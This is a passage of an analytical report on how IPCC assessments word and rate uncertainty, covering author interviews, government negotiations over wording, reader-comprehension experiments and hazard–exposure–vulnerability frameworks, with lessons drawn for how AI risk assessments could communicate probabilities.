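The summaries for policymakers in the two 2019 reports had about 11 uncertainty terms per page, up from an average of 4.3 in AR4. Confidence had also largely displaced the other scales, accounting for 79% of the terms in the summary of the 1.5°C report, 94% in that of the land report and 98.5% in that of the oceans report. Terms for evidence and agreement remained common in the chapters but made up at most 1.5% of the terms in any of the summaries.

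Part of the explanation is who wrote the reports. A single chapter of the 1.5°C report contained 71% of the report's likelihood terms. That chapter also had 42% of the report's authors from Working Group I, the group that has long used likelihood terms the most.

Counts can't show what authors meant by the terms, so Janzwood also interviewed 14 people. They were authors from two chapters each of the land and oceans reports, and IPCC Bureau members who train authors. Most treated likelihood as the output of a model and confidence as their own judgement, but one described "very confident" and "very likely" as similar levels of trust. Some favoured giving both ratings together, while others thought a likelihood already implied high confidence, and one expected the combination to confuse writers and readers. A team working on glaciers had switched to "medium confidence" because its models were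 simple, but an author admitted they had not done so consistently.

The interviewees also differed over whether confidence adds anything to the ratings of evidence and agreement. Most saw it as a mechanical translation of those two ratings. Two thought it added something, because an author who states confidence takes responsibility for the finding, while one who writes "robust evidence" only describes the literature.

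Several IPCC authors blamed inconsistent wording on a lack of time. Authors fit the work around their jobs, and some added the ratings after writing most of the text. They also sometimes used rating terms in their everyday sense. The land report stated that large shifts in land use "will likely be necessary" to sustain food production, where "likely" apparently wasn't meant as a probability.

Fourteen interviews are enough to show that authors interpret the scales differently, but too few to show how common each interpretation is. Only two of the interviewees had worked on a Working Group I report, so the sample includes few of the scientists who use likelihood most.

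### Whether the wording is too cautious

In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) counted 3,191 ratings in Working Group I's part of AR5, of which 1,979 were for confidence and 1,212 for likelihood. They treated "likely" and "unlikely" as equally certain, since calling an outcome unlikely means its opposite is likely, and did the same for the other pairs of opposite terms.

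Most ratings were in the middle of the scales. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence ratings were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The highest level on either scale never made up more than 8% of the ratings in the summaries or the main text of the chapters. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone "remarkably conservative" for a field whose central conclusion is so well established.

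They offer three explanations. The first is that, under the guidance, authors should report the full range of uncertainty, including unlikely extremes. The second is that the climate is complicated, and one well-established effect may have many causes that scientists understand less well. AR5, for instance, stated as a fact that the combined influence of humans and the sun was warming the planet, but gave only low or medium confidence to six of the ten contributors it rated separately. The third is "seepage", in which scientists become more cautious because they expect attacks from people who reject climate science.

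The count does not establish that the IPCC was too cautious. It leaves out the most certain findings, because IPCC authors state these as facts without a rating, as Herrando-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge. It also gives a minor regional trend the same weight as the warming of the planet. Authors can also choose how wide a range to report. AR6 gave both a likely range for climate sensitivity and a wider, very likely range. A team that published only the likely range would look less certain in a count, even though it knew just as much.

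Showing that the ratings are too low would require comparing them with what later turned out to be true. Seepage is plausible, but the count is also consistent with an honest report on difficult questions. An AI company's report could also be full of "medium confidence" for either reason.

### Ratings as bargaining tools

Governments also argue over the ratings. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, uses published notes from the twelve-day online session in 2021 that approved Working Group I's summary for AR6.

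Saudi Arabia's delegates repeatedly asked for numbers or calibrated terms, and often proposed deleting text that had neither. They objected to the statement that human influence had "unequivocally" warmed the climate system. The word stayed, but "climate system" became "atmosphere, ocean, and land". They also objected to describing one cause as "dominant", because it was not a calibrated term, and preferred "main". Germany's delegates, by contrast, asked why the summary called it "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean surface instead of stating it as fact. The authors replied that natural variability could hide the difference for a while.

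*Uncertainty* describes some of this as a cynical use of the rules to slow the meeting and create doubt. That may be true, but the notes record what delegates said, not why, and asking whether a word has a defined meaning is a fair question. A few examples from one session also can't show how often such tactics work. A more worrying effect may occur before the meeting, if authors leave out low-confidence statements because they expect governments to question them. One author told Janzwood that governments would ask why a summary contained such statements at all.

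Delegates can therefore also use fixed definitions against a finding, by objecting to any sentence without a rating. AI companies don't negotiate their reports with governments, but a company's lawyers or marketing staff could use the same argument to remove an inconvenient sentence that has no number.

### Catastrophes that nobody understands well

Summaries that favour high-confidence findings may leave out the outcomes that matter most, because a disaster that nobody has studied will get a low confidence rating however severe it would be.

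AR4, for example, left the rapid flow of ice from the polar ice sheets out of its sea-level projections because it could not be assessed well enough. The report noted the omission, but a planner who read only the numbers would have built sea walls for too narrow a range of sea-level rise. A more recent analysis of how AR6 treats the deep ocean covered 3,000 pages and found 219 major gaps in knowledge, about half of them concerning living things, such as fisheries and ecosystems. The researchers argue that the IPCC's emphasis on certainty hides potentially serious risks. Their count partly supports the IPCC, since the reports disclosed enough for them to find the gaps, but few ministers will read 3,000 pages to find them.

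The IPCC's main answer in AR6 was the storyline, a physically consistent account of how events could unfold, which authors can give without stating a probability. Working Group I used storylines for high-impact outcomes whose likelihood was low or unknown. In its storyline for extreme sea-level rise, Antarctic ice shelves break up early, the ice behind them becomes unstable, and Greenland loses ice faster than models project. This is the reasoning behind the warning that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out. A history of the IPCC's methods for deep uncertainty, where the uncertainty is too great for experts to agree on probabilities, describes storylines as part of a longer effort to include important low-confidence findings.

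Working Group I also separated the chance of a disaster from its consequences. It had medium confidence that the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, would not collapse abruptly before 2100. It stated that a collapse would very likely shift rainfall and weather patterns abruptly. Scientists are more certain about what a collapse would do than about whether it will happen.

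Storylines address much of the objection, but a reader who sees a vivid account without a probability may take it too seriously or dismiss it as fiction. Experts also can't rule out a great many disasters, so someone has to decide which ones deserve a storyline. Still, a good storyline lists the steps that would have to occur, so scientists can look for early signs of each. For AI risks with no track record, a storyline like this may be more useful than a probability that nobody trusts.

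### Disagreement behind a single rating

A rating that a whole team agrees on can also hide disagreement. If ten experts all put the chance of an accident at 25%, the team reports "unlikely". If five instead said 5% and five said 45%, the average would still be 25%, and the team might still report "unlikely", although half of its members would think the chance is too high for that word.

In principle the confidence rating should reveal the difference, but on its own it can't show whether experts disagree or merely lack evidence. The terms for evidence and agreement can show this, but they have almost disappeared from the summaries. Authors also commonly merge several claims from a chapter into one broader claim with a single rating, which can further hide disagreement.

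Many critics of the IPCC want it to collect probabilities from experts individually and publish the spread. It would take less work to use the "divergent" category from the 2017 proposal to rate scientific understanding, which would show readers that the experts or the evidence conflict. Reporting every dissenting view can let one eccentric make a settled question look open, but publishing the number of experts on each side would reduce that risk. Showing disagreement matters more for AI than for most of climate science, because respected researchers disagree far more about the largest AI risks than the experts in this example do.

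### One sentence or two

US intelligence analysts also rate both likelihood and confidence. To prevent confusion, the 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their analytic standards, bars them from combining the two in one sentence. The directive assumes that the two are different. Likelihood refers to an event or development, and confidence refers to the basis for the analyst's judgement, such as the quality of the sources.

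Under this rule, an analyst could not write that climate sensitivity is "very unlikely greater than 6°C (medium confidence)". They would have to give the probability in one sentence and the quality of the evidence in another. Janzwood would prefer IPCC authors to give both ratings, but he suggests something similar to this rule as a fallback in case readers find the combined form confusing.

The rule makes it easier to see what the confidence refers to, and a separate sentence leaves room to give a reason. An AI evaluator might write: "The model is very unlikely (0–10%) to help a novice complete this attack. We have low confidence in that range because we tested the model for only four days." But a journalist or press officer can quote the first sentence and drop the second, which is harder to do with a rating in brackets.

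The directive also defines "likely" as 55–80%, while the IPCC defines it as 66–100%. An AI assessor who uses either vocabulary should print the numbers beside the words, because some officials will have learned the other.

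## Experiments on how readers understand the terms

Psychologists have tested whether readers apply the IPCC's definitions of its probability terms by showing people sentences from IPCC reports and asking what probability the authors had in mind. Most answers are closer to 50% than the definitions allow. Printing the numbers beside the terms partly corrects this error.

### The first experiment

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment with 223 volunteers recruited at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, who each received $10. The volunteers read 13 sentences from AR4, some with altered wording. For each sentence, they moved a cursor along a scale to mark their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability that the authors meant.

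The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups. One saw only the words, and another could also click a button to open the IPCC's table of definitions. A third saw the official range beside each word. The last saw a narrower range, 5 or 10 percentage points wide, within the official one.

A quarter of the readers put "very likely" below 70%, although the IPCC defines it as above 90%. The table of definitions helped only a little. Averaged over the four main terms, 14% of readers with the table gave a range wholly within the official one, compared with 6% of readers without it. Among readers who saw no numbers in the text, 64% put some terms in the wrong order, compared with 50% of those who saw numbers.

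The results for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" may look worse than they should. To get equal numbers of sentences for each term, Budescu and colleagues rewrote four that had said "likely" or "very likely". Three of the rewritten sentences contain a double negative, such as a claim that it is "unlikely" that there has "not" been significant warming, and some readers probably misread them. The researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. This is some evidence that the rewriting did not distort the results for "very unlikely", where two of the three sentences were original, but it can't rule out distortion for "unlikely", where all three were rewritten.

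### Eleven thousand readers in 24 countries

The same team and a colleague repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised the results for an IPCC meeting on communication. Participants read eight sentences. In half of the design, they saw the words with a link to the table of definitions, and in the other half, they saw the range printed beside each word.

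Readers in every sample interpreted the terms as closer to the middle of the probability scale than the IPCC defines them. According to Fordham University, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. The table below combines the results of the two experiments. For the 2009 experiment, "words only" includes readers who could open the table of definitions.

| Term | Official meaning | Median estimate in 2009, words only | Median estimate in 2009, range beside word | Estimates within official range in 24 countries, words and link | Estimates within official range in 24 countries, range beside word |
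|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% | 16% | 32% |

The middle terms did better partly because their ranges are wider. A number picked at random between 0 and 100 would fall in the official range for "likely" about a third of the time, so 38% is hardly better than guessing. For "very likely", a random number would fall in the range only a tenth of the time.

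Errors of this size could change a decision. Suppose engineers tell the council in Aldford that a flood costing $60 million is "very unlikely" within 50 years. They mean a probability of at most 10%, so the expected loss is at most $6 million. A councillor who takes the term to mean 33%, as the median Illinois volunteer did, would put the expected loss at about $20 million. If the engineers said "very likely", the councillor would underestimate the probability and prepare too little.

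Printing the probability range beside the term roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the two extreme terms. It also increased agreement among readers of different languages. But most estimates fell outside the printed range. Some readers may have given their own view of the climate instead of the one the sentence expressed, and others may have ignored the numbers.

### Changing the definitions to suit readers

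If readers don't adopt the IPCC's definitions, the IPCC could adopt theirs. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, took more than 300 Americans' answers to the question of what each term meant to them outside any sentence. They set the boundary between two neighbouring terms at the point where readers were equally inclined to use either. One version of the method gave these ranges:

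- "Very likely" covers 65–100%.
- "Likely" covers 45–65%.
- "Unlikely" covers 15–45%.
- "Very unlikely" covers 0–15%.

The researchers then checked British and Australian readers' estimates against the new ranges. Roughly 40–50% of the estimates fell within them, compared with about 26% within the IPCC's ranges, even though these readers could consult the IPCC's table. The new ranges' greater width explains little of the improvement, because the four together cover 100 percentage points, compared with 87 for the IPCC's four.

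The new ranges would still be a poor choice for risk assessment. An author who is 95% sure could say only "very likely", which would also describe an outcome with a 65% chance. "Likely" would include outcomes that probably won't happen. Readers seem to have few everyday words for the ends of the probability scale, and a report about rare disasters needs those words most. Budescu recommended that the IPCC change the boundaries, print a range beside every term, and let authors give a narrower range when the evidence supports one. The IPCC did not change the boundaries for AR6.

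The Illinois experiment gives good support to the last of these recommendations. Readers who saw the narrower ranges in the sentence gave narrower ranges themselves, and 39% of their ranges lay within the official definitions, compared with 22% for readers who saw the full official range.

### Sentences from intelligence reports

Many readers already have firm opinions about climate change, so it matters whether the same thing happens with other subjects. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment with eight sentences from published US intelligence reports, on topics such as the security situation in Afghanistan. The definitions came from Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose probability ranges do not overlap. The 924 participants were members of the public who had earlier signed up to hear about a research project, and just over half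 were in Australia.

Participants saw the words alone, with a link to a table, with a box that appeared when they moved the mouse over the words, or with the range in brackets. The researchers measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one. If a participant took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they span together, an overlap of 53%.

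The average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with the table, 40% with the pop-up box and 66% with brackets. Only 47% of people with a link to the table opened it, and those who did typically opened it for two of the eight sentences. In the 24-country experiment, readers had opened the table about one time in eight.

Wintle and colleagues also counted how often a reader's best estimate fell within the official range. They compare this with the 24-country study and with an American survey that Budescu's team had published in 2012:

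| Study | Words alone | Table available | Range beside word |
|---|---|---|---|
| American survey, IPCC sentences | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| 24 countries, IPCC sentences | Not tested | 27% | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues, intelligence sentences | 59% | 64% | 82% |

In all three experiments, readers did best when the range appeared beside the word, and a separate table helped little. The large difference in overall results between the climate and intelligence experiments is harder to interpret. The intelligence definitions for these four terms are no wider in total than the IPCC's, but they are less extreme (80–95% for "very likely", for example) and so closer to ordinary usage. People who volunteer to hear about research may also read more carefully. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a reader may reasonably wonder whether "likely" stops where "very likely" begins.

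The IPCC sentences in these experiments gave only one end of each range, as in "greater than 90%". Wintle and colleagues cite a later experiment in which readers came closer to the intended meaning when they saw both ends, such as 66–100%.

Organisations often resist putting numbers in their prose. Barnes tried it in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011. Analysts objected at first because they thought percentages would make a judgement look like a measurement, so the unit used scores out of ten instead. Barnes reported that people got used to the scores and paid more attention to the judgements behind them.

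### Severe outcomes and other languages

*Lost in translation?* (Harris, Corner and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier experiments in which readers interpreted the same probability word differently depending on the event it described, although a fixed definition is supposed to give a word the same meaning in every sentence. Readers assigned the word a higher probability when it described a very bad outcome than when it described a more neutral one. Their answers also depended on how common the event usually is. Severe events tend to be rare, so these two effects may work in opposite directions, and it is difficult to predict how readers will interpret "unlikely" when it describes a catastrophe.

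Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, an early study prompted by the IPCC's scale, also found that an event's severity affects how people understand probability words. They found that people who choose these words understand them differently from people who read them, and suspected that the public would underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports as a result. If readers simply took worse events to be likelier, they would overestimate them instead. Someone assessing AI risk can safely conclude that readers may assign different probabilities to "unlikely" in a sentence about spam and in a sentence about a pandemic.

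Translation adds another source of error. Harris and colleagues compared 110 psychology students in London with 84 in Shandong, China, using the terms from the English and Chinese versions of AR4. The IPCC's Chinese word for "unlikely" literally meant "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. The researchers used a better translation for the rest of their analysis.

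Even with the right words, the Chinese students were further from the IPCC's definitions. Their median for "likely" was 50%, so for at least half of them the word did not warn that an outcome was more probable than not. Only 6% of them ranked all seven terms in the intended order, compared with 37% of the British students. A second study, in London's Hyde Park and a park in Jinan, found the same medians for "likely" and "very likely" among Chinese readers. The British readers in that study did worse with some of the low-probability terms. One woman in Hyde Park said she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

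The study's participants came from only two cities, which can't represent two countries, and it tested the words outside of sentences. But the mistranslation is an error regardless of the experiment, and someone could have caught it by checking. An international AI panel could avoid such errors by asking a few dozen native speakers to assign numbers to each translated term before publication.

### When the unlikely event happens

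Readers may think a forecaster was wrong to call an outcome "unlikely" if it then happens, even though an outcome with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. In *When unlikely outcomes occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark gave people forecasts in words, numbers or a mixture of the two, told them that the event had occurred, and asked how credible the forecaster was. Forecasters who had used numbers alone, whether a single figure or a range, consistently lost the least credibility.

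This counts against the mixed format, which does best in tests of understanding. One possible reason is that readers take "unlikely" as a prediction that the event won't happen, and a number in brackets does not fully correct that impression. In a related experiment, people tended to pick extreme outcomes as examples of an "unlikely" one, even when the word came with a number.

### What "unlikely" implies about the science

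The most thorough study of such implications is *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Climate Change*. It reports eight experiments with 4,150 people, comparing negative terms such as "unlikely" with positive ones such as "a small probability". Both kinds of term convey similar probabilities. In the first experiment, 301 British residents gave average estimates of between 15% and 19% for each of the four phrases tested.

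The phrases differed in whether they led readers to think of reasons for or against a flood. When asked to complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…", 91% of participants chose a reason against a flood, such as the area's distance from the river, compared with 21% for "a small possibility".

Participants then imagined a televised discussion in which a climate scientist says that a 3°C rise is "unlikely". Fifty-three percent thought that this scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% when the scientist spoke of "a small possibility". Participants also saw a graph of projected sea-level rise and were asked for an "unlikely" amount, and 61% named one outside the projected range. A second experiment with 481 people gave similar results. Most of them could read the graph correctly, so confusion about the graph does not explain their choices.

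The television debate may have encouraged people to look for an argument. Later experiments therefore used newspaper headlines or statements from the IPCC. In the fifth, 802 people read one of four statements about global warming under a medium-emissions scenario and estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree with it:

| Statement about 3°C of warming | Scientists expected to agree | Readers who focused on the possibility that it happens |
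|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability that it will reach 3°C | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will reach 3°C | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely not to reach 3°C | 40 | 39% |

Rewording the sentence to say "likely not" did not help, and a plain number worked about as well as the positive phrase. Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases for low-probability outcomes that have good scientific support. They accept "unlikely" for claims that readers can disregard, such as the idea that current climate change is natural.

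Some of the disagreement that readers perceive among scientists may be their own disagreement with the statement. Someone who expects a lot of warming and reads that it is "unlikely" may assume that most scientists would object too. The sixth experiment supports this in part. The wording affected perceived agreement most when the projected warming was low and readers already expected more than that. This effect disappeared at higher projected temperatures, and for winter rainfall in Britain the wording did not significantly change perceived agreement or evidence. The four statements in the table worried people equally, but in the sixth experiment "a small probability" worried them more than "unlikely".

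An earlier experiment by members of the same team, which used a computer game, is more relevant to decisions. Players who read that a landslide was "unlikely" evacuated the area less often than players who read that it had "a small probability". An AI company that wants to reassure readers therefore has a reason to write "unlikely" instead of "a small probability", even though the probability it reports is the same.

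### Experts and confidence terms

Experts have trouble with the terms too. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 survey of 346 experts who were contributing to the AR6 cycle, many of whom skipped questions. Among physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the IPCC's guidance on confidence, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. The figure for physical scientists is based on only 16 respondents.

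The experts saw combinations of evidence and agreement and chose a confidence level for each, or declined to. They gave slightly more weight to evidence than to agreement. Only 12% declined when both evidence and agreement were low, although the guidance tells authors not to state confidence in that case. A survey that asks for a rating may push people to give one, but the experts clearly don't apply the rule automatically, even though it was written for them.

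The experts also put ranges on likelihood terms that came with a confidence level. This is the share of their ranges that lay within the official definition:

| Term | With high confidence | With medium confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | 42% | 20% |

"Medium confidence" made the experts' ranges wider and moved them towards 50%. Kause and colleagues count this as inaccurate, since the official range for "likely" is the same at every confidence level. But Bradley and colleagues recommend much the same adjustment in their account of confidence. The survey therefore shows that stated confidence affects how experts interpret likelihood terms, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to interpret them this way.

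Informed readers who see "very unlikely (medium confidence)" will therefore probably widen the range for themselves, which strengthens the case for printing a wider one.

### From climate sentences to AI reports

Nearly all of these experiments asked people to put a number on one sentence at a time. This is a good way to test what a word conveys, because researchers can change the word and hold everything else constant, but it is very different from how officials use a report. A minister's adviser may read forty pages, discuss them with colleagues, call an author, and care much more about what to do next than about whether "likely" means 60% or 70%. Training might help readers understand the terms, although the survey of IPCC experts gives little reason to expect much from familiarity alone.

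The intelligence experiment is the closest comparison for AI risk statements because its sentences, like many AI assessments, concerned what people and governments might do, which no physical model can predict. In both this experiment and the climate studies, readers interpreted the same terms differently, neglected separate tables, and benefited from seeing a numerical range beside the word. These findings should also apply to AI reports. "Unlikely" tends to draw attention to reasons an event might not happen, and this probably applies to AI reports too, since it comes from how people use the word in ordinary conversation.

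The effects on perceived agreement are less certain to carry over to AI, because they depended on what readers already believed. A phrase that suggests a dispute misleads people about climate change, because scientists broadly agree on the main facts, but it may be accurate for the largest AI risks, on which experts disagree. It is also unclear how distrust of a developer would affect readers. Someone who thinks the company is hiding something may understand that "very unlikely" means 0–10% and still act as if the probability were 40%.

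Instead of "The model is very unlikely to help a novice make a pathogen", a developer could write "There is a 0–10% probability that the model would help a novice make a pathogen". This avoids the negative term "unlikely", and forecasters also kept the most credibility when they used numbers alone. Some readers prefer words, so the developer could add "a very small probability" before the range for them. Juanchich and colleagues' main experiments did not test "unlikely" with its range in brackets, so it is uncertain whether adding the range would remove the impression of disagreement. A developer could find out cheaply by showing a few hundred people the wording with and without the range before publication.

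## AI risk frameworks that borrow hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A reader who sees "0–10%" beside "very unlikely" knows roughly how probable a harm is, but not whether the probability is low because the model is weak, the targets are out of reach or the defences are good. The usual definition of AI risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, doesn't separate these explanations. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces this definition to product safety standards, and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also uses it. Several groups of researchers have instead applied hazard, exposure and vulnerability to AI, and one started directly from the IPCC.

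### Slow collapses and sudden ones

The forerunner of this work, *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018), covered threats to humanity in general. It argued that researchers on existential risk paid too much attention to spectacular hazards, such as asteroids and superintelligent AI, and too little to the weaknesses that could turn a smaller shock into a collapse. In its words, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". The paper borrowed a formula from disaster research, in which existential risk is hazard times vulnerability times exposure.

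They sorted vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food and air. Others result from omission (nobody has built a defence against asteroids), from negligence (security flaws in widely used computer chips) or from intention, as when an intelligence agency keeps quiet about a software flaw so that it can exploit it later. This classification shows where regulation might help, since a law could make the agency report the flaw but couldn't remove the need for food. It also suits AI reasonably well, because a model that is good at finding software flaws does the most damage where someone has left them unfixed.

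Liu and colleagues' scheme is imprecise in places. They define exposure as the interface between a hazard and a vulnerability, which is harder to measure than exposure as the IPCC defines it, the people and assets in harm's way. They also call AI a hazard in one passage and list misaligned AI among the intended vulnerabilities in another.

### Traffic systems, news feeds and care robots

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, applied the three determinants from disaster research to everyday AI systems. Their second paper of that year, *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (2024), illustrates each determinant with a different system. An AI system that manages road traffic is risky because of the hazard, since a malfunction can kill people. A recommender system on a social network may do little harm to any one user but reaches tens of millions, so the main concern is exposure.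 A robot that keeps elderly people company may be fairly harmless and have few users, but those users are easy to hurt, so the main concern is vulnerability.

This helps to explain why the early drafts of the AI Act did not list recommender systems as a high-risk use. Amendments added them only in June 2023, as Schiaffonati, Chiffi and Zanotti (2026) pointed out in *AI-Related Risk*, a lecture at TU Wien. Someone who looks only for dangerous malfunctions will probably overlook recommender systems.

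But the first example, the faulty traffic system, is also about exposure. The fault is dangerous partly because thousands of drivers depend on the system, and it would hurt nobody on an empty test track.

Zanotti and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose models fit this framework badly. If developers can't foresee what people will use a model for, they can't list the ways it could go wrong, the people it could affect or how well those people could cope. It was easy to predict that users would trick a code-writing model into producing malware, but before the model's release it was unclear how to estimate the probability. They call this "severe uncertainty". It is a good reason not to multiply hazard, exposure and vulnerability together, but a weaker reason not to assess them separately, because an assessor can still say which of the three they know least about.

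### Scoring a tool that predicts reoffending

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four categories of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal), mostly by their field of use. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, worked from drafts of the law and objected that the same system can be dangerous in one setting and harmless in another. They proposed assessing risk by scenario instead of by field, using hazard, exposure and vulnerability from the IPCC and, following Simpson and colleagues, response as a fourth determinant. Their example is an AI system that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, a use that the draft classed as unacceptable.

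An assessor begins by listing the drivers of each determinant, which are the particular things that make it larger or smaller:

| Determinant | Drivers in the example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An opaque model, outdated or incomplete training data, a score that does not measure what it should |
| Exposure | Defendants, and legal values such as equality and the right to a defence |
| Vulnerability | Defendants' ethnicity, poverty or lack of education, and judges and lawyers who don't understand the data |
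| Response | Rules on data quality and human oversight, or a ban on using postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity |

The assessor then examines how the drivers interact, using Simpson and colleagues' three kinds of connection. Poor training data and an opaque model compound each other, because the system may consistently overestimate the risk for one ethnic group and nobody can see why. If the model were transparent, the same data would probably do less harm because a defence lawyer could spot the bias. Hazards can also compound with vulnerabilities, as when a biased score does more damage in a society that already discriminates against the group.

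Other risks come from outside the system. If the law does not settle who is liable for a wrongful detention, developers may face lawsuits and investors may leave the market. Regulation has risks too, because a ban gives up any good the tool would have done and the court still has to use something else instead.

Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response together determine the magnitude of the risk in the scenario. Likelihood depends on the hazard and the response, while severity depends on the hazard, the exposure and the vulnerability. A matrix with five levels of likelihood and five of severity then gives one of the AI Act's four risk categories. But Novelli and colleagues give no rule for turning the drivers into a likelihood or a severity. In their example, they assume the category is "unacceptable" without deriving it.

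The matrix would also need narrower likelihood bands for frontier AI. Each band is 20 percentage points wide, and a "major" harm with a likelihood below 20% counts only as a limited risk. A "serious" harm in the same band counts as minimal, the category for spam filters. An assessor who put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten would therefore report the same category as one who put it at one in a million. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that others might fill in the matrix differently, but changing the categories would not separate these two estimates if the bands stayed so wide. The IPCC's likelihood scale reduces this problem by using narrower bands at the extremes.

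The last step is a proportionality test, which checks whether the category's restrictions are excessive. It uses a formula by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

weight = (I × W₁) ÷ (C × W₂)

Here, I is how severely the restrictions interfere with a value that the AI system serves, and W₁ is that value's general importance. C is how important it is to protect a competing value in this scenario, and W₂ is the competing value's general importance. I is 16 for a ban, 4 for the high-risk category, 2 for limited risk and 1 for minimal risk. The other variables use the same four scores.

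In the example, the system serves public safety and threatens the principle of criminal culpability. A ban's interference with public safety scores 16, and the other three scores are all 4. The weight is (16 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = 4.

Novelli and colleagues accept any result from 1 to 4. They consider the restrictions too harsh above 4 and too soft below 1. The idea comes from British safety law, which can require precautions whose cost exceeds their benefit, as long as the cost is not grossly disproportionate. The ban only just passes. If protecting culpability scored only 2 in this scenario, the result would be 8 and the ban would fail.

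With the same scores, a milder rule also passes the test. Putting the tool in the high-risk category instead of banning it changes I from 16 to 4, which gives a weight of 1. So the test doesn't show whether to ban the tool or regulate it strictly, which is probably what a legislator would most want to know. The scores are also judgements. Novelli and colleagues concede that nobody can fix numerical values for EU rights in advance, and suggest that assessors could use rankings instead.

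They also expect critics to object that assessing scenarios takes more work than looking up a field in a list, and that authorities in different countries may reach different answers about the same system. They reply that the European Commission could publish the main drivers for each field, and that companies would save money later because fewer harmless systems would face strict rules. For general-purpose models, which have no single field of use, they think scenarios are the only way to avoid treating every model alike. They have also listed drivers for chatbots, including opaque models and possible breaches of copyright, but have not worked out a risk magnitude.

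### Reasoning about rights without scores

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) shares two authors with the earlier model. It drops the scores but still assesses likelihood and severity before balancing rights. It balances them using defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds until new information defeats it. For example, police might be justified in using facial recognition if it clearly makes the public safer and no less intrusive method would work, but evidence that the system misidentifies minorities could overturn that conclusion.

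They illustrate the method with a university that uses AI to award scholarships. If students consent and the university stores little data, the system promotes privacy, dignity and non-discrimination. If it ranks students by income without their consent, it promotes social assistance but harms privacy. If it ranks them by academic record without their consent, it promotes merit but harms privacy. The assessor compares ways of using the system, and the software could be identical in all three cases.

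This represents rights more faithfully than a score of 16 does, but it has less to do with the IPCC, because hazard, exposure and vulnerability only affect the estimates of likelihood and severity, and the reasoning after that is entirely about rights. Ferrigno and colleagues leave a full formal model and the algorithms to run it to future work. They note that the list of scenarios is longer for a general-purpose model than for any high-risk system, but an assessor would still have to decide where to stop.

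### What researchers have tried so far

None of these frameworks includes a trial on a real AI system. The closest is a trial on a country, in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025). They wanted developers to assess the places where people would use a model as well as the model itself, and proposed measuring a society's vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability covers background conditions such as poverty or reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is what a society can do straight after a shock, and adaptive capacity is what it does over the longer term to reduce the risk.

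They tried this on Australia with public data, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. An existing health security index gave them useful detail on chemical and biological attacks, but they found no cybersecurity index with similar detail. The data suggested some weaknesses, including in medical stockpiles and government security practices. They did not attempt an overall score. Without figures for other countries or a definition of "prepared enough", they could not tell whether Australia's resilience was adequate.

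| Framework | What its creators applied it to | Reach to frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Lists of examples | Superintelligent AI, as one existential hazard among many |
| Zanotti and colleagues | Short illustrations | General-purpose models, mainly to show how hard they are to assess |
| Novelli and colleagues | An imagined tool for predicting reoffending | General-purpose models, through scenarios |
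| Ferrigno and colleagues | Imagined scholarship and facial recognition systems | General-purpose models, through a longer list of scenarios |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Public data on Australia | Misuse of frontier models for cyber, chemical and biological attacks |

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a developer could set stricter safeguards for countries with weak defences. This may work for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it would not work for one that anyone can download. Even a hosted model can help someone in one country attack another.

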